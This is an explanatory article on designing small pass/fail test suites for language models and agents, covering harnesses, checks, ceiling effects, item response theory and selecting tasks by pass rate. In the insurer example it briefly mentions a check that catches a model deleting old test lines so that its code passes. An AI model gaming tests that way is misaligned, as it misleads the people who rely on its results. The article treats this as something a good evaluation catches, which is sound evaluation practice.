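# Small pass/fail test suites for language models: design, ceiling effects and limits

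## What small pass/fail suites are and what they are for

A small pass/fail test suite is a set of a few dozen tasks, each of which a language model either passes or fails. Language models are programs that answer or continue text. Many now also run commands or call other software, and these are called agents. Companies that build products on language models run small suites before they change the model, its standing instructions (the prompt), or the servers and settings it runs on. Many benchmarks, the public tests researchers use to compare models, have the same form, and most of the published evidence on small suites comes from them.

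A company that runs an online shop might use one language model to fix bugs in the shop's code, handle returns through the order system and write notices for customers. The model's supplier has released a new version, and the team wants to switch this afternoon. It has an hour and about $50 to find out whether anything will go wrong. In that hour, the team can run thirty tasks with automatic pass/fail verdicts and keep a record of the results. Many teams start by chatting with the new version instead, but they can't repeat that conversation exactly with the next version, and an impression that the model seems fine is hard to compare with last month's impression.

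### One task, from prompt to verdict

A task is one test with a fixed input and stated conditions for success. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its teaching material about an insurer whose customers can check their claims online. The prompt is a request to add logging to the claim-status service so that the on-call engineer can see which claim a customer looked up and what the service returned. The insurer forbids logging whole responses because they can contain personal data. This rule is in a configuration file that the model reads before it starts, not in the prompt.

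An attempt (some sources say "trial") is one run of the model on one task. The harness is the software that supplies the prompt and tools, runs the attempts and records the results. In this example, the harness first restores the code to its state before a programmer did the same job, and deletes the test definitions so that the model cannot find them. It then copies in the configuration the team wants to test and starts the model, which may read and edit files and run the existing tests.

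The checks run when the model stops. A check decides whether an attempt passed, and it can be a program, another model or a person. The insurer's task has five checks, all programs. The first three confirm that the code still passes its tests, that a style checker finds no faults and that the model has not deleted lines from the old tests to make them pass. The last two search the logs, one for data fields that the insurer has tagged as personal and the other for any complete response. If all five succeed, the harness prints PASS.

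Anthropic then supposes that a colleague shortens the configuration file and deletes the rule about responses, which looks redundant. The model now logs the full response. Four of the five checks still pass, including the search for tagged fields, because no field in the response is tagged. But one free-text field contains a customer's name and phone number, so the fifth check fails, and the whole task fails because there is no partial credit. The harness prints FAIL and the offending log line, and the colleague restores the rule before the change goes any further.

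The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. It measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out for any test of an agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built one harness for nine agent benchmarks, and report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the software around a model could fail silently, making the model look worse than it was. They also found that some suppliers swapped the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so a team's pass rate may drop overnight because its model has changed.

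### The 30-task suite

Suppose the shop's team has written a 30-task suite, with ten tasks for each of its three uses of the model, and gives the model one attempt at each task.

In a typical coding task, the model must fix a function that splits a price into instalments but loses the remainder, so that $10.00 in three parts becomes three payments of $3.33. After the fix, the instalments must always add up to the price and never differ from each other by more than a cent. The check runs a dozen small test programs that the model has not seen, along with the file's older tests.

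In a tool-use task, for example, the model might get a shop's returns policy, a few functions that read and change a copy of the order database, and a message from a customer who wants to return the kettle from her last order and keep the toaster. The model passes if the database then shows one return, for the kettle, with the refund going to the card she paid with, and no other change. This design comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a second model plays the customers of a shop or an airline. An attempt scores 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state and the replies contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. The conversation can take any course that meets these two conditions.

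The instruction-following tasks are the simplest to run. In one, the model must summarize a 600-word notice about a change in delivery times, using exactly three bullet points of at most 15 words each and including the date the change takes effect. A short program counts the bullets and words and searches for the date, but it cannot check whether the summary is good.

If the new version passes 27 of the 30 tasks, its pass rate is 90%. Each task accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

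### Two jobs, two suites

A regression suite holds tasks that the current system already passes, and the team reruns them to see whether a change broke anything. Anthropic advises that its pass rate should be close to 100%, so that any drop is a warning. A capability suite has to show which of several systems can do more, and for that it should start with a low pass rate, on tasks that current models mostly fail. (Once models master such a task, a team can move it to the regression suite.)

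Combining the two in one number hides the very things the team wants to know. Say that twenty of the shop's thirty tasks are routine and ten are hard. The old version passes all twenty routine tasks and three hard ones, 23 in total. The new version passes eighteen routine tasks and six hard ones, which makes 24. The total has gone up, and a team that looks only at the total will switch, although two things that worked yesterday have stopped working. Reported apart, the results are 20 falling to 18 and 3 rising to 6, and they call for different responses: somebody should look into the two new failures before the release, however welcome the three gains are. (With one attempt per task, some of these changes may be luck.)

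Regression suites and capability suites also need different tasks. A task is useful in a regression suite if the model is expected to pass it. A capability suite needs tasks whose outcome is uncertain, because a task that every candidate passes adds the same point to every score. A ceiling effect occurs when most test-takers score at or near the maximum and the test therefore loses information about them. A floor effect is the same loss at the minimum.

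Both effects are visible in an early and rather charming small suite. Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, published nearly 100 tests that he had drawn from his own conversations with language models, and he warned readers that the collection was for his purposes and no academic benchmark. The shortest fits on one line of code: send the model a request for a "hello world" program in Python, run whatever program comes back, and search its output for those two words. In a later results table for six models, Carlini lists 24 tests that every model passed on every attempt, "hello world" among them, and 13 that no model passed at all, such as writing a program that produces a JPEG file directly. Those 37 tests contribute nothing to a comparison of the six. The four best models score between 67% and 71% overall, the other two 48% and 44%, and all of that difference comes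 from the remaining tests. The 24 easy ones would still make a decent regression suite. (The 13 failures are less certain than they look, since two of the models had only a single attempt at each test.)

### Why pass or fail

Teams mostly grade answers as pass or fail, rather than on a scale, because a program can then do the grading. Anthropic describes checks written as code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. Two people who run the same check on the same output get the same result, which is hard to guarantee with a mark out of ten. Anthropic also notes that these checks may reject a good answer in a form nobody expected.

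A pass/fail result also suits a build pipeline, the automatic steps a software change goes through before it reaches users. In Anthropic's insurer example, the suite runs at 2 a.m. every night and whenever someone proposes a change to the model's configuration. A script counts the failed tasks and blocks the change if any failed, so nobody has to read the results when every task passes. Anthropic says a suite of 20 to 50 tasks may require less than a perfect score.

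A small pass/fail suite takes little effort to run, but building its checks can take a lot of work. Srivastava (2026) wrote specifications for 1,014 tasks in *CFAgentBench*, which tests agents on accounting for construction firms, but had turned only 40 of them into validated, runnable checks when he reported his first results. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) cite a benchmark of desktop computer use for which creating each task's check took twice as much effort as creating the task.

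Dong and colleagues focus on the information a pass discards. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, includes one in which the model must speed up a slow database query. The check times the new query, compares the time with a limit and then discards the measurement. They found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold in this way. They re-ran 13 of the 18 with four models, three attempts per task, changing the checks only to print the quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes, but on one task that all three passed every time, the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two.

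Dong and colleagues acknowledge that three attempts per task are too few to turn such gaps into a firm overall ranking. Many tasks also have no such quantity for pass/fail scoring to discard. They found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The shop's instalment bug is similar, since the parts either add up or they don't. On these tasks, pass/fail scoring still hides how badly an attempt failed. An attempt that goes wrong on one odd price out of twelve counts the same as an attempt that breaks the whole file.

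A pass/fail result also leaves out how much the attempt cost. The ten leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are statistically indistinguishable by their passes and failures. Dong and colleagues could work out list prices for four of them, and the median cost of an attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. For a shop that handles thousands of returns a month, that difference could matter more than one additional pass.

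### How large they are and what they cost

Some well-known tests have no more than thirty tasks. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that became a standard test for language models, has two papers of 15 problems a year. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so checking it is trivial. In Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), an open-source version of that year's thirty problems, two small OpenAI models scored 77% and 40%, with standard errors (the typical size of the chance variation in a score) of 8 and 9 points. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard combines the 2024 and 2025 papers. Because the test is so small, the company ran every model eight times on each year's set. It has since stopped testing new models on them because the top seven had reached 96% to 98%.

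Agent benchmarks are similar in size but cost far more to run, because a single attempt can involve dozens of steps and the model re-reads a growing record at each step. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the running costs of several of them from the leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues.

| Suite | What one task is | Tasks | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | A mathematics problem | 30 | About $5 per run with GPT 5.2, from its price and average output | Vals AI |
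| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of a research paper | 45 | Median $66 per run, highest $510 | Ndzomga |
| TAU-bench Airline (part of τ-bench) | A customer's request about a flight | 50 | Median $22 per run, highest $180 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | A real bug report | 50 | Median $163 per run, highest $1,600 | Ndzomga |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | A job at the command line | 89 | Median $0.44 to $2.47 per attempt, four leading agents | Dong and colleagues |

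Costs vary widely around these medians. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports costs of $0.31 to $180 for one run of TAU-bench Airline and $4 to $1,600 for the SWE-bench subset. Much of this variation comes from model prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same amount of input. The harness also affects the cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of several hundred dollars for recent models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That is only a few times the median for the 50-task subset.

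Ndzomga's median costs per task are $3.26 for a bug report and $0.44 for an airline request. At those rates, the shop's ten coding tasks would cost about $33 and its ten tool-use tasks about $4. The ten summaries would add at most a few cents each. One attempt at every task would cost roughly $37, perhaps less, since the instalment bug is smaller than most in SWE-bench.

The hour is also enough if the harness runs tasks in parallel. GPT 5.2 took two minutes on average per AIME problem, so thirty in a row would fill the hour, and agent tasks can take longer. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines, and thirty tasks need far fewer. The team's $50 budget is the tighter limit, because five attempts at each task, which would show whether a pass was luck, would cost about $185.

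## Why easy tasks separate only the weaker models

All six models in Carlini's table passed his "hello world" test, but the test would separate them from a model weak enough to fail it. A task's usefulness for comparison depends on the models as much as on the task. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed around school and aptitude exams, quantifies this. It has been used on the SAT, the American college admission test, to measure test-takers' ability. Researchers apply it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each task as an exam question.

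### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The theory places models and tasks on one scale. Each model has an ability. Each task has a difficulty, which is the ability level at which a model has an even chance of passing it. The probability of a pass, P, depends on the gap between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The graph of P against ability is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. Models with ability far below the task's difficulty almost always fail, and models far above it almost always pass. The curve is steepest where ability equals difficulty, and P is 50% at that point. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, a model two units above passes 88% of the time, and a model four units above passes 98% of the time.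 If a is 2, a model only one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time.

The ability scale has no natural zero, and its unit is easiest to understand as a change in odds. When a = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by 2.7. If one model passes a task once for every failure, a model one unit higher would pass it 2.7 times for every failure.

Ability, difficulty and discrimination can't be observed directly, so researchers record which tasks many models pass and fail, then use a program to find the values that best fit those results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) did this with the published results of 102 models. A team with two versions of one model has far too little data to do the same, so the worked example below uses assumed values.

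### How much one attempt reveals

Suppose someone wants to estimate a model's ability from its result on a single task. The result is useful if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of a pass. It is less useful if the result varies a lot by luck. Fisher information, the standard measure, divides the square of the first quantity by the second:

information = (slope of P)² / (P(1 − P))

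The bottom line is the variance of a result that equals 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise. The slope of the logistic curve is aP(1 − P), as differentiating it shows. Squaring the slope and dividing by P(1 − P) leaves

information = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is 0.5. A task therefore provides the most information, a²/4, about a model whose ability matches the task's difficulty, and that model passes it half the time. The information drops slowly at first as the pass rate moves away from 50%. Ndzomga calculates that it falls to half its peak at pass rates of about 15% and 85%. Beyond those points it drops quickly.

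The formula squares discrimination, so doubling a makes the peak four times as high, and also narrower. Once a model's ability is more than about 1.7 units from a task's difficulty, a task with a at 2 carries less information than one with a at 1. At four units, it carries only a thirteenth as much. An easy task that cleanly separates weak models into passes and failures is therefore especially poor at separating strong ones.

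Information from independent tasks adds up, and the typical error in estimating a model's ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

### The 30-task suite near its ceiling

Suppose all thirty of the shop's tasks have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and four models with abilities of −1, 0, 4 and 5 each attempt every task once. Their expected scores, thirty times P, are about 8.1, 15.0, 29.5 and 29.8.

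The first two models differ by one unit of ability, as do the last two. On average, that unit adds 6.9 passed tasks between the first two but only 0.3 between the last two, which is less than the smallest difference the suite can record. The model with ability 0 would outscore the model with ability −1 in about 96% of comparisons, while the model with ability 5 would outscore the model with ability 4 in about 36%. The last two would tie more than half the time, and the weaker one would score higher in about one comparison out of nine.

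The information formula leads to the same conclusion. A model with ability 4 has a pass rate of 98.2%, so P(1 − P) is 0.018, about one fourteenth of its peak. With thirty such tasks, the typical error is about 0.4 units at ability 0 and about 1.4 at ability 4. The larger error exceeds the gap between the two strong models. The shop would need about 425 such tasks to measure the stronger model as precisely as thirty measure the weaker one.

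The two strong models have similar pass rates, 98.2% and 99.3%, but they differ enough in practice for a shop to notice. Their failure rates are 1.8% and 0.7%. In 10,000 customer returns as hard as these tasks, the first model would make about 180 mistakes and the second about 67. In thirty attempts each, however, they would fail an average of 0.54 and 0.20 times, and nearly half the time neither would fail.

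The four models' scores run from 8 to 30, but nearly all of that range comes from how often the two weaker models fail. A leaderboard listing all four would make the suite look better at separating models than it is.

Hofmann and colleagues observed the effect during the training of a single open model, OLMo2-7B. They tested successive versions of it on HellaSwag, a benchmark that involves picking the most sensible continuation of a text. Over the last 30% of training, accuracy on 500 randomly chosen questions fluctuated around the same level, which on its own would have suggested that training had stopped helping. But when they picked 500 questions to match the model's level and estimated its ability from those, the estimate kept rising until the end of training.

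### SNIPS, a benchmark that weak models pass

A much larger comparison shows that a wide range of scores can be misleading. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download, each with at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models performed intent classification, which means reading a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" and choosing the user's purpose from a fixed list. A voice assistant must do this before it can act.

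One of their datasets, SNIPS, lists only seven purposes. Of the 41 models, 32 scored above 80% on it. BLOOM-7B, an older model not trained to follow instructions, scored 91.4%. The best score was 99.8%, so no model led BLOOM-7B by more than 8.4 points.

BLOOM did very poorly on the harder datasets, scoring 25% on MASSIVE, which has 60 purposes, and 14% on MTOP, which has 117. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the best model overall, scored 62% and 65%. Someone choosing a model for a voice assistant by its SNIPS score could easily have thought BLOOM was a reasonable candidate.

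SNIPS scores ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, the widest range of any dataset in the comparison. Ganesh and colleagues treat a wide range between the best and worst models as a sign that a dataset separates models well, and by that measure alone SNIPS would be their best dataset. But they rightly advise against relying on it, because so many models score above 80%. The wide range comes from the nine models that score 80% or lower.

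Some of the low scores have causes unrelated to classification. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, averaged 0.1% on SNIPS and two similar datasets. Its output was limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its reasoning used them up before it reached an answer.

A harder dataset does not always separate the best models either. The top five models on MASSIVE scored between 69% and 72%, well below the ceiling, but none of the differences between them was statistically significant. They may be about equally good at the task.

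### The floor, and what spreading the difficulties does

The formula is symmetrical, so the same loss occurs when tasks are too hard. In the shop's suite, models with abilities of −5 and −4 would average 0.2 and 0.5 passes, and the better model would usually score no higher. Ndzomga ranked agents on eight benchmarks using only the hardest tasks of each. Averaged over his tests, the correlation with the ranking from the full benchmarks was 0.64, against 0.82 for the same number of tasks chosen at random. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) On tasks that nearly every agent fails, an occasional pass has a large effect on the ranking and may be luck.

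Mixing easy, medium and hard tasks lets a suite compare a wider range of models, but it spreads the suite's information more thinly across that range. The information in one task, added up over the whole ability scale, equals the task's discrimination, whatever its difficulty. Making a task harder therefore moves its information up the scale without adding any.

Suppose the shop replaces twenty of its tasks so that ten have difficulty −4, ten have 0 and ten have 4, all with discrimination 1.

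| Ability | Expected passes, all tasks at 0 | Information | Expected passes, tasks at −4, 0 and 4 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 0.5 | 24.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 0.2 | 27.2 | 2.0 |

Moving from ability 4 to ability 5 now adds 2.4 passed tasks instead of 0.3, but moving from −1 to 0 adds only 2.7 instead of 6.9. The new suite separates models tolerably at every level in the table, but at no level as well as the old suite did near 0. A public leaderboard that has to rank models of every level may need this spread of difficulty. The shop is choosing between two strong versions, and the ten easiest tasks barely help it compare them. It would do better to use tasks that match the level of its candidates.

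### Does one scale fit language models?

The calculations so far make three assumptions that real models do not fully satisfy. The first is that a single number describes a model's ability. The second is that tasks are independent, meaning that for a model of known ability, passing one task does not change its chance of passing another. The third is that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which follows from giving every task in the example the same discrimination.

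If a single ability determined which tasks an agent passes, agents that pass one task should tend to pass the others too. Ndzomga measured the correlation between pairs of tasks on his eight agent benchmarks. It averaged 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 0.08 on the airline part of τ-bench, and 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web browsing. These figures appear to be strong evidence against a single scale of ability, since passing one browsing task barely predicts passing another.

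Low correlations between tasks are weaker evidence of several abilities than they look, because luck alone keeps such correlations low. If two tasks fit the theory perfectly, with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and the models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the results of the two tasks would correlate at only 0.17. If the abilities averaged 4 instead, the correlation would be 0.04, since almost every model would pass both tasks and the few failures would be mostly chance. Low correlations can come from several abilities, from luck in single attempts, or from a ceiling or floor. Most of the eight benchmarks recorded only one attempt per task, so luck probably accounts for a good part of their low correlations.

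Scores on whole benchmarks average out much of the luck, and they correlate strongly with one another. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, taken from a leaderboard in July 2026. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu then applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities behind many scores. The standard test for how many to keep gave one.

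That seems to favour a single scale, but three factors predicted some scores slightly better than one average did. Zhu predicted the scores on each benchmark from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a model's average on the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement appeared with the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

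After an adjustment for release date, the three-factor analysis linked the terminal and tool-use benchmarks mainly to one factor and IFBench, a test of instruction following, to another. If this result holds up, the shop could see a new version get better at fixing bugs and handling returns without getting better at three-bullet summaries. This is tentative, because the standard test did not support three factors.

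Benchmarks also agree partly because the models being compared range from small old ones to large new ones, and the new ones are better at nearly everything. Zhu's main factor followed release dates closely. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied an older leaderboard of open models and found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. Comparing two recent models of similar size removes much of the variation in age and size that makes a single scale fit so well.

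In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) suggests that a single scale may also fit newer models less well. On four benchmarks, one main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. Krakauer notes that the second figure rests on four models, too few to establish a trend.

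A single scale does better within one kind of work. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted the simplest version of the theory, in which all tasks have the same discrimination, to four coding benchmarks. It gave a successful attempt a higher probability of success than a failed one 92% to 95% of the time on the data it was fitted to, and 92% to 93% of the time for new combinations of model and harness on two of the benchmarks. Predictions based only on how often other agents passed each task reached 84% to 85%, so most of the accuracy came from task difficulty and the rest from agent ability. An agent's ability was also close to the sum of one number for its model and one for its harness.

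Even within a single field, test results sometimes depend on more than one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that results on a set of safety benchmarks depend on three abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two distinct abilities in planning. However, *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that language models should be easier than people to place on one scale, because they all began by learning to predict text from the internet.

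In practice, the theory does not need a perfect single scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) follows the usual view in exam research that one dominant ability is enough. Results from Hofmann and colleagues suggest that one ability is most likely to dominate within a single benchmark. They found that a separate single scale for each of their six benchmarks worked better than either one scale for all six or a version with several abilities. For the shop, that would mean separate scales for coding, tool use and instruction following.

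Independence has had less attention. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) tested it on several question-and-answer benchmarks by checking whether results on pairs of questions were still correlated after accounting for the fitted abilities and difficulties. On average they were not, but on HellaSwag about 1% of pairs exceeded the usual warning level, probably because the questions shared a template or a topic.

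Small agent suites are more prone to this problem than those benchmarks. The shop's ten tool-use tasks share one returns policy and one set of database functions. If the new version misreads the refund function, it may fail most of the ten. If all ten always passed or failed together, they would provide only as much information as one task, and adding up their information as if they were independent would greatly overstate what the suite can measure.

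The assumption about the order of difficulty matters most when two models are close. On a single scale, the more able model has the better chance on every task, even if the tasks differ in discrimination. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and found pairs of models for which this fails. Two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, were only seven correct answers apart overall, but OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug was better at logic puzzles with three objects. Which type of question is harder may depend on the model, and a single ability can't explain why each model was better at one type.

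Some of these reversals have little to do with reasoning. Two variants of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, differed by only four answers on 250 multiple-choice questions about humorous misspellings of names. One variant led by about 30 percentage points on questions where the correct answer was A, and the other led by about 35 where it was C. Luo and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs do not show how common such reversals are. The shop's tasks have no lettered options, but formatting habits could have a similar effect. A model that habitually ends a summary with an extra line would fail every task that requires exactly three bullet points, however well it summarizes.

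The ceiling remains when a model has several abilities, because a task that it passes 99% of the time gives little information about whichever ability the task depends on. The total also becomes harder to interpret. With all difficulties at 0 again, a version with ability 5 in coding and tool use but only 1 in instruction following would pass about 27 of 30 tasks on average, and so would a version with ability 2.3 in all three. The first would average 9.9, 9.9 and 7.3 passes in the three groups, failing more than a quarter of the shop's summaries and hardly anything else, while the second would average 9.1 in each group, failing about one task in eleven of every kind.

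## Choosing the tasks and setting their difficulty

So far we have assumed how hard each of the shop's tasks is. A real team starts with no tasks and finds out how hard each one it adds is by running models on it. It also has to make sure that failures are the model's fault and not the task's.

### Where the tasks come from

In January 2026 Anthropic advised teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Many teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Anthropic argues that most changes early in an agent's development have large effects, which a small sample can detect. Suppose the shop's first returns agent never opens the returns policy, and adding an instruction to read it lifts the pass rate from 40% to 80%. A 30-task suite would then gain about 12 passes, which would rarely happen by chance. A later improvement from 90% to 92% would add only 0.6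 of a pass on average, so Anthropic says that mature agents may need larger and harder suites. The shop's model is already good, so its thirty tasks can catch a serious breakage but will usually miss a slight decline.

Anthropic recommends drawing tasks from the checks people already make by hand before each release and, once a product is live, from the bug tracker and the support queue. It suggests prioritizing the failures that hurt users most.

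The manual checks cover what has to keep working, such as a plain return within the deadline. The current version probably passes most of them, so they suit a regression suite. The support queue holds things the system got wrong, which suit a capability suite until somebody fixes them.

Suppose a customer complains that she paid partly by gift card, returned one item, and got the whole refund on her credit card. To turn the complaint into a task, someone at the shop replaces her name and address with invented ones, rebuilds the order in a copy of the database as it stood before the mistake, and writes down what the database should contain after a correct return. A clerk who handles returns is better placed than a programmer to do the last step. Anthropic encourages product managers, salespeople and customer-support staff to write tasks themselves, with a coding agent to handle the technical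 part.

Writing tasks is easier early on, when the product's requirements translate directly into tasks. Anthropic warns that a team that waits has to infer the intended success criteria from a running system.

### Writing a task that two experts would judge alike

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passed. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves.

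Many natural requests don't meet this standard. "Give the customer a fair refund for the scratched toaster" could mean the full price to one clerk and half the price to another. The shop can fix the task by adding a line to the policy that sets the refund for cosmetic damage. The summary task from the 30-task suite has a less obvious fault if the notice gives two dates, 1 March for new orders and 4 March for deliveries. Either could be the date the change takes effect, so a model could read the notice correctly and still fail.

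The instructions should make clear everything the check requires. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line jobs, which showed how a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the check looked in only one location. Anthropic also describes a fault that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in several of its own tasks. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the check required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions failed and models that ignored the stated goal did better.

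Each task also needs a reference solution, a known output that passes every check. It proves that the task is solvable and that the checks accept at least one right answer. For the instalment bug, the shop can use the programmer's fix, and for a return, it can use the database after a clerk has processed the return by hand. For the summary, somebody has to write three short bullet points.

A reference solution is better evidence that a task can be solved from its instructions when it is written by a colleague who has seen only those instructions, because the task's author already knows where the check will look for the file. Running the checks on an attempt that does nothing is also useful, since that attempt should fail. Ndzomga cites a review of ten widely used agent benchmarks, seven of which either let a trivial agent pass or gave credit for wrong results.

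The suite should also include cases where the model should not act. If all ten of the shop's tool-use tasks involve customers who are entitled to a refund, an agent that refunds everybody scores ten out of ten. If three of those tasks instead involve a return after the deadline, a customer who only asks how returns work, and someone asking about another person's order, the same agent scores seven.

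When Anthropic built tests of web search for its Claude chatbot, it included questions that required a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A suite with only the first kind would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything. Even with both kinds, the team had to revise the prompts and tests many times to get the right balance between searching and answering from memory.

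### The pilot

Before adding any task to the suite, the team should run it on several models and read the records of what they did. The shop might write 60 candidate tasks, twice as many as it needs, and try them on four models: a weak one, the version it uses now, and two strong ones from other suppliers. At the costs estimated earlier, running each model once on every task would cost about $300. That is six times the budget for a release test, but it is a one-time expense.

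The first use of the pilot is to find faulty tasks. If a strong model never passes a task in a hundred attempts, Anthropic says, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable. A small team can't run that many attempts, since a hundred at one bug fix would cost about $326 at the median rate. Five failed attempts are much weaker evidence, because a model that passes a task one time in five will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. The team can learn more by reading one or two of the failed attempts and judging whether the failures seem fair.

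CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers, shows how much such reading can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the checks rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%, though an unknown part of the gain came from the harness. A team that had trusted the 42% would have thought the test was hard and would stay useful for years.

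The pilot also gives a very rough estimate of each task's pass rate. With five attempts, a task that a model passes exactly half the time will show a pass rate of 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% in three out of eight pilots. The estimate is good enough to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard, but not to rank them within those groups.

### Selecting by pass rate

A task gives the most information about a model that passes it half the time, as the formula in the previous section shows. Ndzomga's rule, based on this, keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time. It doesn't require fitting abilities or difficulties.

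He tested the rule on eight agent benchmarks, with more than 70 model configurations and 33 harnesses. In each test he used the results of some agents to choose tasks, then used those tasks to rank agents whose results he had held back. Some of the held-back agents used a harness that none of the others had, and some had joined the leaderboard later. He compared their ranking with the one from the full benchmark.

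The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on each benchmark except SciCode, which had too few suitable tasks. It cut the 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified to 21 tasks, saving a median of about $95 per run. Across all eight benchmarks, rankings based on the selected tasks had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full rankings, compared with 0.82 for random selection and 0.84 for greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the task that most improves the prediction of earlier agents' scores.

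The advantage varies widely between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had results from 101 agents with five attempts at each task, all three methods scored 0.98 or 0.99. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark, the 30–70% rule scored 0.92, random selection averaged 0.81 with a low of 0.54, and greedy selection scored 0.61 because it had overfitted to the agents it was trained on. The best argument for the rule is that it never did badly when enough tasks fell in the band, whereas a single random draw might.

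Some of the agreement is expected, because the full score includes the selected tasks, and tasks of middling difficulty account for much of the difference between agents' totals. The agents also ranged from weak to strong, which made them easier to rank. When Ndzomga tested agents with an unfamiliar harness, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order. Those were probably pairs with similar scores, like the two good versions a team might be choosing between.

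The rule fails on SciCode, a benchmark of programming problems from scientific research, where only four of the 65 tasks fell within the 30–70% band. Four tasks allow only five possible scores, so many of the 24 agents must tie, and the correlation dropped to 0.74. Four randomly selected tasks gave a correlation of only 0.36. When fewer than a tenth of the tasks fall inside the band, Ndzomga advises widening it to 25–75%, then to 15–85%, and running the full benchmark if that does not help. Without SciCode, the average correlations are 0.94 for the rule, 0.88 for random selection and 0.86 for greedy selection, so a good part of the rule's lead over random selection comes from this one benchmark.

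The reduced task set preserved agents' rankings much better than it predicted their scores. Ndzomga also tried to predict each agent's full score from the reduced set, and measured success by the share of score variation that the predictions explained. With the best method for each benchmark, this share was 90% when he held back one agent at a time. It fell to 65% for agents with a new harness and 54% when he held back a random fifth of the agents, while the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions for agents with a new harness were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, but the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

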